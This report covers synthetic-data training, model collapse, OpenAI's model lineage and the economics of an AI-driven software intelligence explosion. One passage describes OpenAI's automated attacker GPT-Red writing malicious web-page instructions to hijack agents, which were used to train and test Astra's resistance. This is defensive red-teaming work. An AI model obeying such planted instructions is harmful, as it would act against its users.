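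| Data for each new model | Predicted error of 10th model (first model = 1) | Predicted long-run limit | Measured loss of 4th language model (first model: 1.82) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the last model's output | 10 | None | 2.39 |
| Only the last model's output, in growing amounts | 2.9 | None | 2.18 |
| Original data plus all models' output | 1.55 | 1.64 | 1.74 |

The predicted error grows as n when new data replace old, and as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n when the replacement set also grows. When new data are added to the old, it grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The original data keep the error bounded, but in this theory the later models are still worse than the first.

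The language models did slightly better than the theory predicts, with their loss falling from 1.82 to 1.74. But the later models also trained for longer, so this does not show that the synthetic stories taught them anything new. A version of the experiment with a fifth of the stories allows a rough check. One pass through the original stories gave a loss of 2.56. Adding three generations of synthetic stories lowered it to 2.28, but going through the original stories three times lowered it further, to 1.99. In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation prevented outright collapse, but details such as glasses seemed to vanish from the generated pictures.

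Later work has not settled whether this counts as a solution. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says that collapse is inevitable with synthetic data alone and that even a small proportion of it can cause collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data ends up worse than one trained only on real data. The disagreement is partly about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider it avoided if the error stays bounded, while others define it as any loss of quality compared with real data. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the size of the training set changes.

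A developer short of text needs to do more than avoid collapse. Adding model outputs without selecting among them increases the amount of training text, but not what models can learn from the finite stock of human writing.

### Checking the outputs

Developers usually filter a model's output before training on it. They discard programs that fail tests and solutions with wrong answers, so the remaining data can be better than the model's average output.

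In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) studied the selection of synthetic data using a small network that calculates the eigenvalues of matrices, a standard problem in linear algebra. After they trained it on 200,000 solved examples, it solved 20.2% of new problems to within 1%. They then trained new networks on solutions it had generated. Without selection, even 10 million synthetic examples produced a worse network than the original. When a perfect checker removed the wrong solutions, accuracy nearly doubled.

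The checker need not be perfect. Suppose a share p of the solutions is wrong, and the checker keeps a share φ of the right ones and ψ of the wrong ones. Right solutions outnumber wrong ones in the selected data if

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

A checker that keeps every right solution and a quarter of the wrong ones can select useful training data from a model that is wrong almost 80% of the time. For an idealised problem with two possible answers and unlimited data, Feng and colleagues proved that a new model trained on this checker's selections is always right if the original model's error rate is below 80% and always wrong if it is above. In the eigenvalue experiment, new networks began to beat the original when the checker let through about half of the wrong solutions.

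A more capable model is not necessarily a better checker. Feng and colleagues also trained Llama 2, an open language model, to summarise news articles, and compared ways of selecting its best summaries for further training. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but its selections were no more useful than random ones. Llama 2's own selections did lead to an improved model. Feng and colleagues attribute this improvement to the news articles, most of which were new to the model, because choosing among its own summaries could not have added new information about how to summarise.

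Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out what happens when a model trains repeatedly on outputs that pass an imperfect checker. In their theory, which uses linear regression, the model ends up agreeing with the checker. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 2.0, the checker's knowledge centres on 2.1, and the first model estimates 1.6. Over several rounds the estimate might rise to 1.8, then 2.0, then 2.1, so the model improves until it reaches the true value and then gets slightly worse. If the first estimate had been 1.95, the model would have ended up less accurate than it was at the start. A stricter checker changes how quickly the model reaches 2.1, but not where it ends up.

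A good checker can still greatly improve a poor model. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on those of its own outputs that a checker selected. Its final digits looked about as good as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without a checker, the same repeated retraining caused the model to collapse.

The checker also has to accept the full range of good outputs. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) examined organisations that select synthetic data by comparing it with their own limited data. Selecting data this way removed the variety that repeated training needs and led back to collapse. For example, a hospital that treats only elderly patients might reject realistic records of children.

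### Searching before training

A model can also produce better training data by making many attempts at each problem. Feng and colleagues measured the improvement using their eigenvalue network.

| Candidate solutions per problem | At least one is right | The network's preferred solution is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 34.9% | 19.7% |
| 10 | 43.1% | 19.5% |
| 25 | 53.2% | 19.3% |
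| 50 | 60.4% | 19.2% |

With 50 candidates, the network found a right solution three times as often as with one. But it couldn't identify the right one, and the solution it ranked first became slightly worse as the number of candidates grew. Only an outside checker could turn the extra attempts into better data. A student trained on those data might then find in one attempt what its teacher found in 50, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned to predict the results of its own searches. But the returns diminish quickly. Going from 10 candidates to 50 takes about five times the compute and raises the share of problems with a right solution among the candidates from 43% to 60%.

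### Where new information enters

Suppose a developer uses last year's model to write mathematics training data for this year's model. The table shows the process from start to finish.

| Step | What it can add | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Questions the old model has never seen | The supply of problems at the right difficulty |
| Generating solutions | Rare good solutions, but no new facts about the world | Compute, and whether the old model ever succeeds |
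| Checking solutions | Which solutions are right | The checker's errors and the range of tasks it covers |
| Mixing in human text | Facts and rare cases that the old model missed | The stock of text |
| Training the new model | Speed and reliability on what previously took many attempts | The new model's capacity to learn |

A checker's verdicts carry less information as the model improves. If a fifth of the solutions are right, a verdict of right or wrong carries 0.72 bits on average. If 99% are right, it carries 0.08 bits, because the developer could nearly always guess it. Problems that the model never solves are also uninformative, since every verdict is "wrong". To keep the process going, the developer needs a steady supply of problems that the current model solves some of the time. This helps explain why the gains from self-training in Strozzi's experiments slowed even though the checker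 was exact.

Mathematics and programming are favourable cases because a computer can check a proof or run a program at any level of difficulty. For a news summary or a business plan, the checker is usually a person or another model, with the limits that Yi and colleagues describe.

### Followers and the frontier

Distillation is most useful to a developer that has fallen behind. The developer can learn from a better model that someone else has paid to train, and Busbridge and colleagues found distillation worthwhile in that situation. Companies that sell access to their models usually provide the output text but few of the token probabilities, so the developer loses some of the information that Hinton and colleagues described. It can make up for part of this loss by choosing problems and asking the model for full solutions.

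Suppose the leading developer trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, and a follower then matches that model with 10²⁶ FLOP by training on its answers. The compute needed for that level of capability has fallen tenfold, but the leader could not have saved compute this way, because the answers did not exist until its model did. A rapid fall in the compute needed to match existing models is therefore weak evidence about how quickly the best models would improve on fixed compute. If the leader stopped improving, followers could catch up by distillation, but they would need some other method to go further.

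A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, so it has to build a better teacher from the models it has. It can use search with a checker, or combine specialists as Schmitt and colleagues did. Hinton and colleagues averaged ten speech-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each network alone classified 58.9% of the slices of sound correctly, and the average of all ten classified 61.1% correctly. A single student of the ten reached 60.8%, keeping most of the gain at a tenth of the size, but the developer had to train all ten networks first. Averaging works because the networks make different mistakes. Ten students of the same teacher would probably make more similar mistakes, so a second round would likely gain less.

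## What leading laboratories carry over between generations

Barnett expected developers to reuse weights for a few generations at most before starting over. OpenAI seems to have done roughly this, building its leading models on one base for well over a year before doing new pretraining runs in 2026. Companies rarely disclose which base a product uses, so parts of this history come only from outside analysts and the trade press.

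### The lineage of OpenAI's models

OpenAI released GPT-4o as its flagship in May 2024 and its first reasoning model, o1-preview, that September. Kourabi and Patel (2026) reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series were all built on GPT-4o's base model. According to them, post-training alone drove 18 months of gains. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 noted in *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光* that OpenAI has never confirmed this account.

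*TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) had made the narrower claim that, since GPT-4o, OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run and widely deployed the result as a new frontier model. That would still be true if OpenAI had trained smaller base models in the meantime. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Redwood Research guessed that o3 used GPT-4.1, a slightly better base model than GPT-4o.

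These accounts could all be right if GPT-4.1 was GPT-4o with further training. Before applying reinforcement learning, developers often continue pretraining a base model on new data, a stage called mid-training. Kourabi and Patel think this is how OpenAI's models acquire more recent knowledge, and they expect OpenAI to use 5 to 10 trillion tokens for it. By comparison, DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens for all of V3's pretraining. Two models said to share a base may therefore differ by a large amount of training.

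| Model | What OpenAI has said | What outsiders report |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (2024) | Its reasoning ability came from large-scale reinforcement learning | GPT-4o base |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | It came from a new pretraining run | OpenAI probably did little effective reinforcement learning on it |
| o3 (April 2025) | It used ten times o1's reinforcement-learning compute | GPT-4o base, according to Kourabi and Patel; probably GPT-4.1, according to Redwood Research |
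| GPT-5 (August 2025) | It combines a fast model, a reasoning model and a router that chooses between them | GPT-4o base |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | It has a new base | First fully retrained base since GPT-4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | It came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips | All those chips took part in pretraining |

OpenAI may have started each model from the shared base and repeated the post-training with better methods, instead of continuing from the previous model. In that case, beyond the shared base, OpenAI carried over to o3 only the data, training tasks and know-how it had built up while making o1, and not o1's own weights.

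The evidence for a new base model is firmest for GPT-5.5. Greg Brockman told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the model, then codenamed Spud, was "a new base" and "a new pre-train" that brought together about two years of research. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* that OpenAI had not fully retrained a base since GPT-4.5. However, The Information had reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was developing another newly pretrained model, codenamed Garlic. It is unclear which product, if any, came from it.

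Company statements and news reports together make it very likely that OpenAI trained a new base for Astra. OpenAI told reporters the size of the run, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). 财经网's *GPT6正式发布* (2026), a short Chinese news item, reports more specifically that the 100,000 chips were used for pretraining. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "big bets across pre-training", and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions changes to the composition of the pretraining data. But the system card's section on data and training names no base and does not specify whether the run began from random weights.

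Version numbers don't reliably show whether a model reuses an earlier base. GPT-5.5, for example, has a new base despite its name. The name of the successor in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* suggests further training on Astra's base but does not establish it.

### What post-training on an old base achieved

If Kourabi and Patel are right, the old base supported a lot of progress. METR measured a time horizon of about 9 minutes for GPT-4o and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, a fifteenfold increase in 15 months. Kourabi and Patel also cite GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Expert graders rated GPT-5.2's work at least as good as a human expert's on about 71% of tasks.

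Part of this progress came from expanding a stage of training that had been small. Redwood Research guessed that o3's reinforcement learning used about as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining. Since o3 used ten times as much as o1, the increase from o1 to o3 would have taken less compute than one GPT-4 pretraining run. The next tenfold increase would take as much compute as nine more such runs. Redwood Research thought companies had enough chips in 2025 for about 30 times o3's amount. Beyond that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total compute. A laboratory with fixed total compute could make this kind of shift once but could not keep repeating it.

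### Why OpenAI paid for a new base

OpenAI already had a larger base model in GPT-4.5, but it was expensive to run. According to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, the company charged 15 times as much for its input tokens as for GPT-4o's, and 10 times as much for its output tokens. Reinforcement learning requires a model to generate many attempts at each task, so a base model that is expensive to run is also expensive to post-train. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, AI companies more broadly had to trade off pretraining, post-training and serving customers because they did not have enough compute for all three. They also did not have enough chips in one place for a much larger pretraining run.

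By late 2025 OpenAI had more compute and, reportedly, better methods. 华尔街见闻 relays The Information's report that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff the company had solved important problems in pretraining. The improvements reportedly let a smaller model hold knowledge that had previously required a larger one. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and about two weeks later Sam Altman reportedly declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT.

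Barnett's arithmetic also gives a reason to replace an old base when compute is growing quickly. If compute grows fivefold a year, a run made two years later has 25 times as much, so even reusing the old weights with no loss would add only 4% to it. If compute grows 1.49-fold a year, reuse would add 45%. OpenAI's decision to start again is therefore weak evidence about what it would do if its compute stopped growing.

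It is hard to tell how much the new base models contributed. GPT-5.5 responded as quickly as GPT-5.4 and needed fewer tokens, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), but OpenAI doubled the price per token. Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, varied greatly between tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
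| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combined score) | 60.9 | 61.2 |

OpenAI changed pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment training at the same time, so these scores cannot isolate the effect of the base.

### Google, DeepSeek and products built on Kimi

Google publishes more about lineage than OpenAI does. Google states in its model card that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released a few months later, is based on Gemini 3 Pro, according to its model card. Google thus appears to pretrain a new base for a major generation and reuse it within that generation. Its statement about Gemini 3 Pro rules out inherited weights, but not training on text that earlier Gemini models wrote.

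Google has also relied less on post-training. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Gemini 2.5 Pro's post-training used under 5% as much compute as its pretraining. They say that Google, Anthropic and xAI made significant gains by scaling up pretraining while OpenAI apparently kept its old base model.

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that releases its weights, has documented its reuse in technical reports and model cards. It pretrained V3 in 2024 and applied reinforcement learning to the same base to make R1, its first widely used reasoning model. For V3.1 it continued pretraining that base on another 840 billion tokens, about 6% of the number used for V3. It trained V3.2 from V3.1's weights but switched to a less computationally demanding form of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. This changed an important part of the architecture without discarding the weights. For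 V4 it pretrained new models of different sizes.

Other companies can build on open weights too. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, started its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Cursor's Lee Robinson said the base accounted for about a quarter of the compute behind the final model. The total was therefore about 1.33 times the compute Cursor used itself. This advantage exceeds the 1.25-fold limit for a frontier developer whose compute grows fivefold a year, and Cursor did not have to pay for the original run.

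### Training environments, data and infrastructure

A laboratory that discards a model's weights still has the tasks it used for reinforcement learning. Each task needs an environment, a simulated workplace with a goal and a way to score the result. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI has bought hundreds of imitation websites, at about $20,000 each, on which models practise using a browser. OpenAI can reuse these websites for later models without paying again. Three hundred would cost $6 million, which is little compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

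The methods for producing environments may last longer than the environments. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a public project that turns past changes to open-source software into programming tasks. It began with 450,000 proposed changes. A language model wrote instructions for installing each program, and the system ran the program's tests before and after the change. It kept a task only if at least one test failed beforehand, every failing test passed afterwards and no working test broke. This left 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the original number. A developer can run the same process on newer software when its models have mastered the old tasks.

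Developers also keep records of what earlier models did in these environments. Kourabi and Patel report that Meta included such records in the mid-training data for a coding model. Training on these records is a form of distillation, so the new model does not need the old one's architecture.

Redwood Research distinguishes hand-built environments from better algorithms. A company can keep spending money to accumulate such environments, but they do not multiply the value of its training compute as a better algorithm does. If models can generate good environments themselves, the supply depends less on human labour.

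Infrastructure carries over less completely. Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the software it used for GPT-4. Brockman said he had spent most of the previous 18 months on the computing infrastructure for large training runs. Each increase in scale apparently requires new engineering, though engineers can start from what they learned last time.

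### Magic's report on its training recipe

A training recipe is the set of choices that determines how a run turns compute into a model. It includes the architecture, the data mixture and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights). Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, describes one in unusual detail in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026).

Magic's first attempts to train larger models kept failing. Its engineers fixed bugs, worked out how settings should change with model size and got low-precision arithmetic to work as well as the slower high-precision kind. They then made training more efficient through tens of changes whose effects multiplied. Thirty changes that each improved efficiency by 8%, for example, would make training ten times as efficient.

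Magic says it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for about $0.5 million. A run ten times larger, costing about $4 million, predicted Magic's test texts better than any publicly available open base model. The company measured loss in bits per byte, which is similar to log-perplexity but can be compared across models with different tokenizers. The table shows how many times more compute each rival used than Magic's recipe would need to reach the same loss.

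| Test material | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private computer code | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Recent research papers | 45 | 41 | 35 |
| Correct solutions to private mathematics problems | 127 | 58 | 15 |

Magic's advantage over the best closed models is probably smaller. Magic cites evidence that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 is 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, and that Meta's Muse Spark is 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2. Dividing the Kimi K2 column by these figures gives Magic a lead of about 12 to 23 times over Kimi K3 and 9 to 18 times over Muse Spark. Magic could not test the base models behind Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's models because they are not openly available.

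Some of the gain comes from specialisation. Magic chooses its data to suit programming and AI research and gives low priority to subjects such as local news and sport. Its recipe was 120 times as efficient as DeepSeek V4 Pro on computer science papers, but only 21 times as efficient on mathematics papers. The tests measure how well base models predict text, so they do not show how well a finished product would do a programmer's job.

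Even with these qualifications, a recipe can be worth far more than old weights. Suppose a developer used one unit of compute last year and has five this year. Inheriting last year's weights perfectly would give it the equivalent of six units, while a recipe twice as efficient would give it ten. The recipe would also double the value of every later run. But a developer whose compute stayed fixed would have to keep improving its recipe to make progress, because reusing the same recipe would produce an equally good model each time. Magic found that many changes that help tiny models do not help large ones, so testing new ideas properly takes a lot of compute.

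### The role of other models in training Astra

Axios reports OpenAI's statement that Astra was its first model whose training was supervised to a significant degree by other models. 财经网 goes further, reporting that a model from the previous generation was deeply involved. Neither report explains what the supervision consisted of. The models might have graded Astra's answers during reinforcement learning, watched the run for technical faults or looked for signs of unwanted behaviour. The role matters because a grader affects what the new model learns, while a model that watches for faults mainly saves engineers' time.

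According to the system card, OpenAI used GPT-Red, an automated attacker introduced with GPT-5.6, to write malicious instructions of the kind an AI agent might encounter on a web page, and then trained Astra to ignore them. In OpenAI's tests, resistance to such attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks fell from about 38 in every thousand to about 2. In separate tests, attackers tried to make Astra give harmful help, and an attacker that had not helped produce the training data wrote half the prompts. Astra refused at high rates there as well, which suggests that it had learned more than how to recognise one attacker's style.

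GPT-Red is a favourable case because OpenAI can check whether an attack succeeded, and the attacker can keep producing new attacks as the target improves. OpenAI has not quantified the compute or labour that other models saved in the rest of Astra's training.

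## When earlier models do the research for later ones

A model that grades its successor's answers or monitors a training run for faults saves its developer some work, but the argument for acceleration is about AI systems doing all the research that goes into their successors. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, sets out the best-known version. Eth and Davidson assume that the stock of chips stops growing once AI does all the research, so any acceleration has to come from software.

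### The argument's three premises

**AI systems will be able to do every task in AI research.** In early 2025, Eth and Davidson could cite only partial help, such as completing code, summarising papers and generating training data. Laboratories have since reported much larger contributions, but people still direct the research.

**Better software gives developers more or better AI researchers.** If a developer halves the compute needed to run each AI researcher, it can run twice as many on the same chips. Eth and Davidson count an improvement in the researchers' ability as a doubling of software if it raises research output as much as doubling the number of copies would.

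A company with enough chips to train a frontier model in 2025 could probably have used them afterwards to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and Eth and Davidson expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. But the first systems able to do the research might need to run for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts until efficiency improved.

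**Progress accelerates if the extra research outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.** Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers' worth of ideas double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, so progress slows. If it takes only three papers, they need a month and a half, so progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

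### The condition for acceleration

Let S be the level of software and R all the research done so far. Eth and Davidson assume that they are related by a power law:

S = R^r

The exponent r is the returns to software research. When R doubles, S grows by a factor of 2^r, so r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles once. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, the amount of research done each month is proportional to S:

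dR/dt = kS

where k is a constant. Differentiating the first equation gives dS/dt = r × R^(r−1) × dR/dt. Replacing dR/dt with kS and dividing by S gives the growth rate of software:

(dS/dt)/S = rk × R^(r−1) = rk × S^(1−1/r)

The last step uses R = S^(1/r). If r is above 1, the exponent 1 − 1/r is positive, so growth speeds up as software improves. If r is below 1, the exponent is negative and growth slows down. If r is 1, the exponent is zero and growth is steadily exponential.

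When r is above 1, the pace of growth doubles with every r/(r−1) doublings of software. With an r of 1.25, this takes five doublings, a 32-fold improvement. With an r of 0.8, the exponent is −0.25, so the pace halves every four doublings. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Length of the 10th doubling | Time to improve 1,000-fold | Time to improve a million-fold |
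|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 4.8 months | 25 months | 13.7 years |
| 1 | The same | 1 month | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.25 | 13% shorter | 9 days | 5.8 months | 7.2 months |

With an r of 1.25, the formula gives infinitely good software after 7.7 months. This cannot happen, because r must fall to zero as software approaches the limit set by a fixed number of chips. Eth and Davidson see no reason why that limit should be just above the first systems that can automate AI research.

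Progress can be fast at first even when r is below 1. With an r of 0.8, software would improve more than a hundredfold in the first year. Eth and Davidson work through an example where r is 0.7, and software improves roughly 30-fold in a little under a year. They think this might be similar to a normal year of progress from hardware, spending and software combined.

The derivation assumes that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, but in practice some would duplicate each other's work. This duplication weakens the effect of r being above or below 1, though the threshold stays at 1. If doubling the number of researchers raised the rate of progress by only 41%, an r of 1.25 would double the pace after ten doublings instead of five.

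### Harder ideas are already part of r

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the explosion may not follow if ideas get harder to find. It cites work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research.

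This evidence is compatible with an r above 1. Eth and Davidson put r at about 7 for computer hardware and 5 for graphics chips, though both figures may be too high. Chip companies still needed growing research budgets because better chips did not do the research themselves. With a constant number of researchers, R grows by the same amount each year, and the growth rate of S is inversely proportional to the time elapsed, so it is half as high after 20 years as after 10, whatever the value of r. Bloom and colleagues' finding describes technologies without a strong feedback loop, while Eth and Davidson ask what happens when the technology itself does the research.

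The objection is stronger as a warning about the future value of r, because developers can collect some gains only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, gives the examples of removing duplicated text from web data and correcting the balance between model size and training data.

### How researchers estimate r

Researchers can estimate r before AI systems do all the research. If software and research effort both grow exponentially, r is approximately the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a typical improvement of 28% a year by the roughly 7% annual growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an r of 4. They advise treating this figure with great caution.

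Tadepalli applies the same method to the compute needed to run language models. Efficiency has been improving about 2.5-fold a year, and staff at leading laboratories has been growing about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithms is 0.92/0.86, which gives an r of 1.07. The table also includes estimates that Eth and Davidson took from Epoch AI, and one for language models by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

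| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 | Not given |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Not given |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Solving logic problems | 3.5 | Not given |

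*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion, but acknowledges that the data are limited and the models simplified. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but many of the ranges include 1, so the data cannot rule out a slowdown.

Both growth rates are uncertain. Epoch AI's Anson Ho now puts software progress at about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold. Many earlier estimates used threefold, and switching to tenfold would roughly double r. The other growth rate is based on staff counts, which ignore changes in researchers' skill and in the compute they have for experiments.

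Eth and Davidson also adjusted the estimates by judgement. They thought that better post-training could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new abilities missed by efficiency measures could raise it by perhaps another factor of two. This gave them a best guess of 1 to 4, which they then lowered to between 0.5 and 2 because the number of chips would no longer be increasing. The range includes a slowdown only because of this reduction, which has little data behind it.

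If r is close to 1, it will be hard to tell early on whether it is above or below 1. With an r of 1.1, the pace of progress doubles only after 11 doublings of software, and with an r of 0.9 it halves after nine. Software would have to become hundreds of times better before the two cases looked very different.

### How much progress might fit into a year

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, estimates the size of the acceleration. It begins when a developer replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. Davidson and Houlden then simulate progress with three uncertain quantities:

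- **The initial speed-up.** Software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. This is far less than 900 because the compute for experiments stays fixed.
- **The returns to research.** They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after allowing for limited compute.
- **The distance to the limit.** Software can become between a million and 10¹⁶ times as efficient before it stops improving.

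Davidson and Houlden conclude that more than three years of AI progress would probably (about 60%) fit into less than one year. They give about a 40% chance that it would fit into four months, and about a 20% chance that ten years of progress would fit into one. A year of progress here means a recent year's gains from compute and software together. Since they attribute half of those gains to software, three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvement.

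Much of this speed would come from the initial jump. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed at that pace, one year would bring eight years' worth of software improvement, or four years of overall progress. The feedback loop matters more for the larger outcomes.

The simulations also lower r by an equal amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is ten orders of magnitude away, or about 33 doublings, r falls below 1 after five or six doublings, and the pace slows from there. Davidson and Houlden describe the forecast as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and are especially unsure about the distance to the limit.

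### Experiments need compute

AI researchers have to test their ideas, which requires chips. If a laboratory already uses all its chips for experiments, a thousand more researchers might only make the queue longer. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily research labour can substitute for compute, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute.

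The condition for an explosion depends on σ:

- **If σ is above 1,** labour can substitute for compute well enough that the condition is still r > 1.
- **If σ is exactly 1,** the condition is r × (1 − γ) > 1, where γ is compute's weight in research. If labour and compute matter equally, r has to exceed 2.
- **If σ is below 1,** fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort. With a σ of 0.5 and equal weights, a developer that starts with balanced amounts of both can at most double its effective research, however many AI researchers it adds. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

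One study used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering 27 company-years. As compute became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used much more of it per employee. This gave an estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) of 2.58, which suggested that labour could substitute well for compute.

But experiments on frontier models also became larger, so Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimate using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford instead of its raw compute. The cost of one such experiment had risen faster than wages. This version gave a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

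The data cannot show which version is right. Lacking better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed over time. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

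Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute an experiment needs. If researchers could train a model of GPT-3's size on a laptop, each could run experiments of that size. In Whitfill and Wu's second version this does not help, because the same algorithms also make the frontier model more advanced, and a near-frontier experiment still takes the same share of the chips. So the reply holds only if researchers can keep learning from experiments far below the frontier.

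There is some evidence that small experiments can predict results at larger scale. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Small experiments may also miss methods that only help stronger models. Reasoning training, for example, would probably have been wasted on a model as weak as GPT-2. Apart from running small experiments, abundant AI labour could use less compute by finding bugs before an experiment starts, choosing experiments more carefully and stopping them once the result is clear.

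In interviews that Davidson and Houlden cite, AI researchers guessed that having only a tenth of their compute would make them 40% slower. This suggests that compute is a moderate bottleneck, but the researchers' answers concern today's teams and may not apply to a laboratory with hundreds of times as much labour per chip.

### Progress that depends on larger training runs

Another objection is that much of software progress may depend on larger training runs, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, suggests. If so, the estimates of r are too high because they give researchers too much credit.

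To illustrate the problem, Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient, but the two models' algorithms don't seem different enough for that. Ho suspects that better data and the growing benefits of scale account for most of the difference.

The correction could be large. If r counted only the gains that do not depend on scale, about 9% a year by the estimate discussed earlier, and research effort grew 2.4-fold a year, r would be about 0.1. That figure is too low, because the 9% is probably an underestimate and staff numbers grew more slowly for much of the period. But it shows how much the case for acceleration depends on what happens to software progress when training runs stop growing.

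Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which capability equals training compute (T) multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithm quality (A). If A and T are both 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling A alone changes nothing, while doubling both raises capability to 40,000. In this case, even a huge number of AI researchers could not improve the models without more chips.

Their less pessimistic explanation is that developers may have found methods that suit larger runs because they were preparing for such runs. A developer with a fixed number of chips would have reason to look for methods that help at its existing scale. Better data might help too, and Ho thinks it possible that AI systems could drive an explosion just by building better reinforcement-learning environments. Ho notes that capabilities improved during the year before February 2026 without much growth in training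 compute.

Ho nevertheless leans against runaway acceleration, because developers would probably have found large gains at fixed scale already if they were easy to find. Ho gives about a 15% chance that software will improve by five orders of magnitude in a year after AI automates AI research. Training also takes time, which could slow the loop even if researchers never ran short of ideas.

### Tasks that AI systems cannot do

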